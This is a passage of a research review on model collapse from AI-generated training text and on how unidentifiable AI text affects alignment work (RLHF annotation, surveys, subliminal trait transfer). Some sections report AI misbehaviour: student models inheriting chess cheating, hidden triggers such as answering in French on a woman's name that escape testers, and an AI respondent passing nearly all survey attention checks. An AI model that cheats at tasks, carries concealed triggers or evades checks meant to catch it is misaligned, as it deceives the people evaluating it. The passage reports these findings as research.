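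If spammers could get 200,000 views for $1,000 in the open forums but only 20,000 in the verified ones, requiring members to prove they are human would be worth considerable inconvenience. If they could still get 150,000 views in the verified forums because people rented out their credentials cheaply, the platform would do better to spend its money on moderators. The platform would also need to count how many established members stopped posting in each group and ask them why. For a forum for abuse survivors, cutting spam by 90% would not justify losing a fifth of its members.

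## Whether models degrade when their training text cannot be sorted

The posts and pages that people publish today become training text for the next AI models. Visokay and colleagues call the public web the largest source of such text, and few other sources cover as many subjects. Developers' demand for training text has grown quickly. Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion.

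A model trained on an earlier model's output learns the errors in that output and gets no training on what the output omits. Repeating this over successive models reduces their variety and accuracy, which is called model collapse. If nobody can tell AI text from human text, developers can't prevent collapse by removing the AI text, and they would need another remedy if the threat is serious.

### Collapse in a bell curve

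In the simplest case, a bell curve takes the place of the language model:

1. Draw n samples from the true curve.
2. Fit a new curve to them, using their mean and their average squared distance from that mean, which is the variance.
3. Discard the samples, draw n new ones from the fitted curve, and repeat.

Samples lie a little closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the fitted variance is on average slightly too small:

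expected variance after a round = (1 − 1/n) × variance before it

With n = 100, each round keeps 99% of the variance on average, so the average after 100 rounds is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original variance. A typical run keeps only about 13%. The average is higher because a few runs keep much more.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n when fitting the variance keeps its expected value constant from round to round. But *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1 if the rounds continue forever. This happens because each round multiplies the variance by a random factor, and a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves 99% of the original variance.

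Rare cases disappear first. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of someone who rolls a die ten times, never gets a 2, and reweights the die to match, so that it can never show a 2 again. A fair die shows no 2 in about 16% of sets of ten rolls. In a larger collection, only rare things are likely to be lost this way. Suppose each of 10,000 documents has a one in 10,000 chance of mentioning a certain disease. There is a 37% chance that none of them does, in which case the next model learns nothing about it from them. A disease with a 1% chance per document will almost certainly appear in about 100 of them.

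Language models can lose rare cases even faster because many run with settings that avoid improbable words. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) explains that these settings keep rare material out of the generated text the next model trains on.

### The experiment behind the alarm

Shumailov and colleagues trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then used the model to generate the next 64 tokens after each block of 64, which produced an artificial collection of the same size. They trained the next model on that collection and repeated the process for nine generations.

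Training on the original articles improved the model's perplexity on them from 115 to 34. Models trained only on generated text scored 20 to 28 points worse. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. But when each round of training included a random 10% of the original articles, performance fell only slightly.

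The result also depends on how the models picked their words. Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so removes much of the variety. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos, 2025) compared several methods. After nine generations of training only on synthetic text, SmolLM2's perplexity rose from 13.4 to 88.9 with beam search, but only to 14.8 when the model sampled words according to their probabilities. Sampling helped GPT-2 much less. Its perplexity rose from 29.3 to 59 with sampling, compared with 78 with beam search.

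### Keeping the old text

Existing web text remains available after a model is trained, so model output can add to it rather than replace it. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested both cases with small language models trained on simple children's stories. The error grew from round to round when each model's output replaced the previous training text, but stayed level or fell when they added the output to all the earlier text.

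They explain the difference with linear regression, which predicts a number from d inputs. The first model learns from T noisy examples. It then labels T new examples, with fresh noise of variance σ², for the next model to learn from. The first model's expected error is:

E = σ²d / (T − d − 1)

If each batch replaces the last, every round adds the same amount of error, and the total after n rounds is n × E. If the batches accumulate, batch i makes up only 1/i of the data when it arrives. Its noise shifts the fit by 1/i as much, which adds 1/i² as much squared error:

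error after n rounds = E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) ≤ E × π²/6

The upper limit is about 1.64 × E, no matter how many rounds follow. The table also includes an intermediate policy, which discards the old data but generates a larger synthetic set each round. Its error grows roughly as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n.

| Rounds | Replace the data | Replace with ever larger synthetic sets | Keep everything |
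|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × E | 1 × E | 1 × E |
| 10 | 10 × E | 2.9 × E | 1.55 × E |
| 100 | 100 × E | 5.2 × E | 1.63 × E |
| No limit | No upper limit | No upper limit | 1.64 × E |

By round 100, the original examples make up 1% of the accumulated data, but they still keep the error from growing without limit. Keeping all the data protects rare details less well. In a similar test on pictures of faces, models trained on all the accumulated data still generated a range of faces but apparently stopped generating glasses and accessories.

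### When more data stops helping

A bounded error can still be higher than developers want. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, study a regression on a mixture of real and synthetic examples. When there are many examples per input and the synthetic data are poor, the error is approximately:

error ≈ σ²d/n + p²c²

Here n is the total number of examples, p is the synthetic share and c² measures how much the synthetic data differ from the real data. More examples reduce the first term but not the second, so larger training sets eventually stop helping.

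The researchers warn that even 1% of synthetic data can cause this kind of collapse, but the effect at that share may be small. If σ² and c² are both 1, a 1% synthetic share makes the second term 0.0001, which exceeds the first only beyond 10,000 examples per input. At a share of 24%, roughly that of AI text on the web, the second term is 0.058 and exceeds the first beyond about 17 examples per input. If the synthetic data are better and c² is 0.1, that threshold rises to about 170.

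Dohmatob and colleagues also trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on mixtures of original and generated stories. Even moderate amounts of generated text slowed the improvement from additional training text. In their regression model, giving synthetic examples less weight doesn't solve the problem, because the best weight approaches zero as the data grow. Developers would have to discard nearly all the synthetic examples, which requires being able to identify them.

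These results are compatible with those of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who asked whether the error grows without limit, not whether it keeps falling. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. In one case, a measure of image error doubled by the fifth round and then leveled off. The original researchers called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited it as evidence that keeping old data prevents collapse.

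Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic rise in error as long as new text is added to the old. They calculate that, in a simple model of repeated sampling, a collection as large as the web would take trillions of rounds to lose all its variety. They expect models to lose some rare material but don't know how much or how fast. Schaeffer and one coauthor also worked on the experiments with accumulated data, so they are defending their own earlier conclusion.

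### Mixtures like today's web

More recent work supports the view that a steady supply of human text prevents the worst outcomes. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) repeatedly trained a 125-million-parameter GPT model on Wikipedia text mixed with its own output. The output collapsed without real text but remained stable when each round included 10% real text. That is a much smaller share of real text than on today's web, where most pages still contain no AI text. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) derives conditions on the mixture and the sample sizes under which a simplified language model improves over repeated rounds.

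The developers in such a loop don't need to know which texts are human, as long as enough of them are. However, stable output can still underrepresent rare subjects. Suppose every model writes about a rare subject half as often as its training text did, and the next model trains on a fresh mixture of human text and that output. If the AI share is s, the subject's frequency settles at this fraction of its frequency in human writing:

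(1 − s) / (1 − s/2)

When 24% of the training text is AI-written, the subject keeps 86% of its normal frequency. At 90%, it keeps 18%, and with no human text it eventually disappears. The halving is an assumption, but the example shows how a model could remain fluent while retaining less and less information about unusual subjects.

### Sorting by something other than origin

If developers can't filter by origin, they can still filter by date, source, quality or correctness.

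Date is the most dependable of these, since pages archived before ChatGPT's release can't contain its output. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the leading companies already hold such archives. In the regression, keeping old data limited the error. But an archive from before late 2022 has nothing on later laws, discoveries or software. If doctors first described a rare disease in 2025, everything written about it dates from when AI text was common, and models are likely to lose rare subjects like this.

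Choosing text from trusted sites reduces the share written by AI but does not eliminate it. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the most central sites have about half the AI share of the web as a whole, and that .gov and .edu sites have less than .com sites. But the most central sites supply only 2.7% of the pages in the study, while the two least central groups supply 70.5%, including pages by a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville. A developer who drops those two groups to avoid AI text also loses much of the unusual human writing at risk from model collapse.

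Developers already use quality filters, but these may favor AI text. Many are classifiers that score pages by their resemblance to a set of good examples. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that the filter for DCLM, a public training collection, was trained with AI-generated instruction data as good examples and ordinary web pages as bad ones. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that another such classifier favored short texts because its good examples happened to be short. Language models used as judges may also favor AI text. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025), two Llama models strongly preferred machine-written summaries to human ones until the researchers trained them further.

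*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tested filters on the output of tools that people use to feed junk to AI companies' crawlers. One filter kept only 3% of the pages from Nepenthes, which traps crawlers in a maze of generated text. Another kept 93.6% of the code from a tool called Poison Fountain, although an audit found defects in 66.5% of a sample. Filters are much better at recognizing gibberish than plausible code that doesn't work.

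Filtering may also matter less as developers train with more computing power, according to *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026). But the study used web pages from before 2023, which probably contained little AI text, so it doesn't show what happens when earlier models wrote a large share of the pages.

Correctness is a better test where a machine can check it. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) describes running a program as the natural way to correct synthetic code. A proof checker does the same for a proof in Lean. Such checks cover little of what people write, and they don't protect variety, since a million correct programs could all solve the same few problems in the same way.

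### Detectors as a guard against collapse

Drayson and colleagues tried to prevent collapse with an imperfect detector. When they sampled the next training set, they made passages less likely to be chosen the more likely the detector thought they were AI text. The detector had an AUROC of 0.94 on subjects and a model that were not in its training data. With equal amounts of human and AI text, the final models' perplexity was 1.5% to 26% lower than that of models trained on the whole mixture.

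The weighted sample even produced better models than a perfect filter that removed all the AI text. This suggests that some of the AI text was useful, though the weighted sample also contained more passages. The models had at most 360 million parameters, and the test covered only further training of existing models.

If attribution is impossible, these weights carry no information, and the method amounts to drawing passages at random. *SynthSentry* (2026) proposes a way to detect AI text in unlabeled training data, but it too needs some measurable difference between AI and human text. Many of the essays that Dycke and colleagues collected also switch between human and AI wording so often that a filter would have to cut them into fragments.

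AI text that nobody can recognize can still cause trouble when models train on it. It would be harmless if the total variation distance between human and AI text were zero, but even a small distance can matter. In the bell-curve example with 100 samples, each fitted curve is typically about 0.05 from the one before. That difference is too small for any detector to be much use on a single sample, yet most of the variance is gone after 100 rounds. At the same distance, AI text could leave out a group of subjects that makes up 5% of human writing. A reader with one text would hardly ever notice, but a model trained on billions of texts would underestimate how common those subjects are.

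### Synthetic data that developers make on purpose

Developers also generate training text deliberately, often with good results. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) had models rephrase low-quality web pages. Replacing half of a high-quality training set with these rewrites raised the benchmark score by 1.17 points, to 12.99. With every prompt the researchers used, training only on synthetic text was worse than mixing it with original web text.

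This is consistent with the evidence on collapse, because the developer controls the process. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) argues that synthetic text should stay grounded in a source document, because models that write without one may lose rare material. A developer who has the source can check the rewrite against it, limit the synthetic share and remove a faulty batch later.

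Developers can do none of this reliably with unlabeled AI text from the web. Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong year for a battle and 200 websites publish its answer in different words. A developer who finds those texts on the web may take them for 200 independent accounts and train the next model to repeat the mistake, while one who had generated them would know they came from one model and could count them as one source.

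### Origin or quality

The remaining dispute is whether AI text harms later models because a machine wrote it or only because much of it is bad. The experiments on children's stories favor the second view. AI models had written even the "real" stories in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' and Dohmatob and colleagues' tests, so those results can't show that human authorship matters. The error term p²c² also supports this view, because it is zero if the synthetic data match the real data perfectly, whoever wrote them.

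People who worry about where text comes from can reply that a quality filter judges one page at a time, so it can miss that a collection of accurate, well-written pages omits unusual subjects. Developers could look for such gaps by comparing new text with an old archive, but they couldn't easily tell whether a subject had become rarer because models produce less text about it or because people had lost interest.

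An experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers would take human web pages from before late 2022 and have current models write pages on the same subjects from ordinary user prompts. Fact-checkers who didn't know the origin would sort both kinds into accurate and inaccurate pages. The researchers would then train models with several billion parameters on four mixtures, each combining the same old archive with one of the following:

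| | Human pages | AI pages |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Mixture 1 | Mixture 2 |
| Inaccurate | Mixture 3 | Mixture 4 |

In the two AI mixtures, each new model would write the next batch of pages, and the fact-checkers would sort them again. The human mixtures would receive batches of old human pages of the same size. After five generations, every model would answer 10,000 questions about facts that appear on only a few pages of the archive and 10,000 about common facts.

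If the models trained on accurate AI pages did as well as those trained on accurate human pages, even on the rare facts, developers could ignore where text came from and spend their money on checking its accuracy. If the models trained on AI pages matched the others on common facts but scored five points lower on rare ones, developers would also need a continuing supply of new text that they knew people had written. Without attribution, they would have to get it from writers they had paid or supervised.

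## What alignment research loses when human text cannot be identified

Paying people to write doesn't guarantee human text, because they can use chatbots. This is a particular problem for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Alignment researchers rely on human text when they collect people's judgments, when they want training data free of another model's tendencies, and when they treat web text about AI as written by people.

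### Human judgments

Many developers align language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) calls it the dominant technique. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. Paid annotators rank several possible answers to the same prompt.
2. The developer combines the rankings if several annotators judged the same answers.
3. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings.
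4. The developer trains the main model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

If an annotator pastes the answers they were asked to compare into a chatbot and submits its choice, the reward model learns to predict the chatbot's choices instead of the annotator's. The developer then tunes the main model to match those choices and reports the result as what people prefer.

Paid workers were already using AI in 2023. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, summarize medical abstracts. They trained a detector on 128 human summaries from an experiment published in 2019 and 320 summaries written by ChatGPT. Depending on the threshold, it flagged 33 to 46% of the 46 new summaries as AI-written. It flagged none of the five that workers had typed without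 pasting anything.

Software can now take a survey by itself. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which are questions meant to catch careless people. One question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, and the program always typed 17. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) found that text detectors easily catch simple AI use but do little better than chance against programs that imitate a whole respondent.

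Westwood acknowledges that nobody had a precise measure of how often this happens. Three later studies tried to measure AI use: *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026), *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026), and a study funded by the survey company Prolific, described in *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (Retraction Watch).

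| Study | What counted as suspected AI use | Lowest rate for a platform or group | Mechanical Turk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin | Copying questions and pasting answers, or admitting AI use | 8% (Prolific, five-minute survey) | 83.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Failing any of five tests, such as one for unnatural typing | 6% (Prolific) | 41% |
| Prolific's study | A flag from the company's own checker | Under 1% (12 companies together) | About 16% |

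The rates differ partly because the studies looked for different things. Xu and Malkin's method also catches people who only used AI to polish their answers, while Zhang and colleagues looked for programs that complete the whole survey. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), one of whom works for Prolific and another of whom used to advise it, accuse Westwood of confusing these two problems. Some of the suspicious data may also come from people. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a global industry of people who fill out surveys for money, some of whom barely speak English.

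Suspect answers can change a study's result. Zhang and colleagues asked people how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Mechanical Turk respondents gave an average rating of 2.33, compared with 0.86 among people tested in person. When the researchers removed the responses flagged as suspect, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, and the remaining difference could have been due to chance.

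The same could happen in RLHF. Suppose 60% of people prefer a short answer to a long one, but a chatbot picks the long one 90% of the time. If 6% of annotators let the chatbot choose, the short answer still wins 57% of comparisons. If 41% do, it wins only 39.5%, and the developer trains the model to be long-winded. The long answer wins most comparisons once more than 20% of annotators let the chatbot choose.

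The developer might not notice that labels are corrupt. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) deliberately corrupted the labels used to train small reward models. The reward signal halved once a sixth to a third of the labels were corrupt, but the standard accuracy measure barely changed.

Purely human ratings also have faults. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on whether an answer was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts (*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*). *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that people working with AI produced better data than people alone, especially on objective tasks such as mathematics, although different models showed strong biases as annotators. A developer who knows which model helped can test for its bias, but can't if annotators hide that they used AI.

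Researchers have shown that paid respondents use AI and that suspect answers can shift results. None of their studies examined the annotators whom AI companies hire, so it is still conjecture that a released model has been tuned to another model's preferences because its annotators used AI.

### Traits that pass between models

A model can also acquire another model's traits from text that has nothing to do with them. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, describe the experiment:

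1. The researchers instructed one model, the "teacher", to love owls.
2. They had it write sequences of numbers and removed any output that referred to the trait.
3. They trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same original model, on those numbers.
4. They asked the student to name its favorite animal.

The training made the student choose owls 48 percentage points more often. Teachers that researchers had trained to misbehave also passed on their misbehavior through numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

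A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows how this can happen. Suppose its answer to a number prompt is a + 2b and its preference for owls is 3a + b. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises its a by 0.3 and its b by 0.1, so its owl preference rises by 1 and its number answer by 0.5. The student trains only to match the teacher's number answer. The smallest change that does this raises a by 0.1 and b by 0.2, and it also raises the student's owl preference by 0.5. If the student were a different model, with an owl preference of 3a − 2b, the same change would lower that preference by 0.1.

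Cloud and colleagues gave a more general mathematical argument for models that share their starting weights, and found no transfer between models that didn't. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) have since found that transfer is possible without shared starting weights, but much weaker (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*). They trained many students on number sequences and compared them with control students whose teachers had no special preference.

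| Teacher and student | Students that named the animal more often than every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

The first three rows are for models with 160 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards. Many of the strongest transfers between different models came after training long enough to worsen the students' general language ability.

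Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, doubt that the effect is robust. LoRA is a training method that saves compute by adjusting a small add-on instead of all the model's weights. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student model named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test began with the same standard instructions as the training, and 12.9% without them. But Tang and colleagues found transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model, so LoRA isn't always necessary.

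Training on another model's output can transfer more than animal preferences. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained student models on numbers from a teacher that cheated at computer chess by tampering with the game. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. But they learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens, which ordinary text doesn't reveal. In another test, students saw only text on unrelated subjects, written by a teacher trained to count letters. Their accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, and to 59.8% with a modified training method. Traits can also last beyond one round of copying. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) trained chains of models on one another's output and found that a trait faded only slowly once the first student had it.

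Screening the content doesn't stop this, because no single passage has to mention the trait. Gisler and colleagues told a teacher model to love dolphins, had it paraphrase sentences on other subjects, and removed any paraphrase that changed the meaning. The student model's preference for dolphins still rose by 19 points, and it rose by 18 points even when the sentences insulted dolphins. The effect was strong for only two of the five animals they tried. *Mechanist* (2026) likewise found that training data can pass a safety screen and still transmit harmful tendencies.

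Knowing which model wrote a text would help, because a developer could examine that model, but it wouldn't be a complete safeguard. Tang and colleagues found that teacher models with similar preferences could pass them on to very different degrees, depending on how the models had acquired them.

It is still a conjecture that unlabeled web text spreads traits this way. In the experiments, all the student's training text came from one teacher, while web text comes from many models and people. Most web text also enters at the start of training, when a new model has random weights and shares no starting point with the models that wrote the text. The risk seems greater later in training. If a company pays people to write sample answers and some of them use its chatbot, the company may train a close relative of the chatbot on the chatbot's output, which is roughly the setup where transfer is strongest.

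### Text about AI

Models may also learn how to behave from what people write about AI. A model trained on many stories about treacherous AIs may act like one when told that it is an AI, a danger the researcher Alex Turner called "self-fulfilling misalignment" in 2025.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. One was trained on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, which showed AIs behaving badly for one model and well for the other. The researchers then described situations to each model, such as designing its own successor, and asked it to choose between a good and a bad course of action. The table shows how often each model chose the bad one.

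| Training text | Questions that the invented documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The researchers then trained all four models as assistants. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about good AIs chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on text about bad AIs now also did better than the ordinary one, which the simple version of the hypothesis doesn't predict. Tice and colleagues compare this result with 2025 experiments by Maini and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, in which including toxic text in pretraining ultimately helped make models safer.

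The experiment shows that text about AI can change a small model's answers. It doesn't show that such text makes a large model scheme, since choosing between two listed options is much easier than deceiving someone. The researchers could also afford only one run per condition, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary by chance.

A developer doesn't need attribution to act on these results, because AI models wrote the helpful documents and the researchers found text about AI using a list of words and phrases. Attribution would matter more for unlabeled chatbot conversations, which show an AI's behavior without discussing it. A developer who could identify these conversations could remove the ones in which a model lied or flattered the user. But Tice and colleagues didn't test such conversations separately, so the effect of these conversations is still conjecture.

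### Test questions in the training text

Alignment tests are only informative if the model hasn't seen the answers. Suppose a model behaves well in 60% of unfamiliar dilemmas, but 300 of a test's 1,000 dilemmas have leaked into its training text with the approved answers. If it gets all 300 right and 60% of the rest, it scores 72%.

Leakage is a demonstrated problem for tests of ability. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba, had seen so many test questions that even training with random rewards raised its scores. Random rewards don't indicate which answers are right, so the models had probably memorized some of them. The researchers had no access to Llama's training text to check it for leaks, so they relied on indirect signs, such as scores close to chance before any further training.

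AI text makes leaked questions harder to find because a chatbot can restate a question in words that a search for the original would miss. People can paraphrase questions too, so attribution would only partly solve this. Writing new questions and keeping them private works better. Tice and colleagues took a similar precaution by writing no documents for 1,503 of their questions, which makes the last column of their table more convincing.

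### Working without attribution

The most dependable way to get human judgments is to watch people make them. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, consider live sessions the strongest form of verification but warn that they take much more staff time. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* also rates supervised or identity-vetted settings as less risky. Westwood says in Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) that the technology to verify human participation exists. However, a personhood credential wouldn't stop a verified annotator from asking a chatbot for answers.

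Cheaper measures, such as disabling pasting, work less well. When Xu and Malkin did this on Mechanical Turk, they still suspected at least 27.5% of participants of using AI, and 29.4% of responses were useless, such as "traffic jam" in answer to a question about data policy.

A developer could supervise annotators for just a sample of the comparisons. At two minutes each, 2,000 comparisons take 67 hours of annotators' time. If supervised annotators prefer the short answer 60% of the time, the margin of error is about two points, so the developer would probably notice if a much larger unsupervised group preferred it only 57% of the time. This seems the best value of all the adaptations, if both groups come from the same pool and being watched doesn't itself change people's choices.

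Text from before ChatGPT is another reliable source of human writing. Some of the models Tang and colleagues studied were trained on the Pile, a text collection from 2020, so they are useful for comparison with models that may have learned from chatbot transcripts. But old text can't show how people today want an AI agent to handle their bank account, and it also contains plenty of fiction about evil machines.

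AI companies willing to store their models' output despite the loss of privacy could also search it for the answers that annotators submit. The search would miss text from other companies' models. That gap matters more for annotators' preferences, which any chatbot can distort, than for inherited traits, which pass mainly between related models.

Finally, researchers can test how a dataset affects a model without knowing where the data came from. They train one copy of the model on the dataset and another on a trusted dataset, then compare how the two copies behave. Each full training run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours on a high-end AI chip. But Tice and colleagues also got strong effects by adding documents in a final stage of a billion tokens, which would take about 36 hours if training time is proportional to the number of tokens.

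Researchers are also developing tools that describe what changed, so testers don't have to guess. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) tries to put into words what a dataset has taught a model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites one method that recovers a teacher's hidden trait from its data and another that describes hidden behavior from changes in a model's weights.

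Such tests are promising because they would work even if human and AI writing were indistinguishable. But they can miss a trait that appears only under certain conditions. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained a student model on numbers the teacher generated. The student answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and to none with a man's name or no name. A tester who never tried a woman's name would have concluded that the numbers were harmless.
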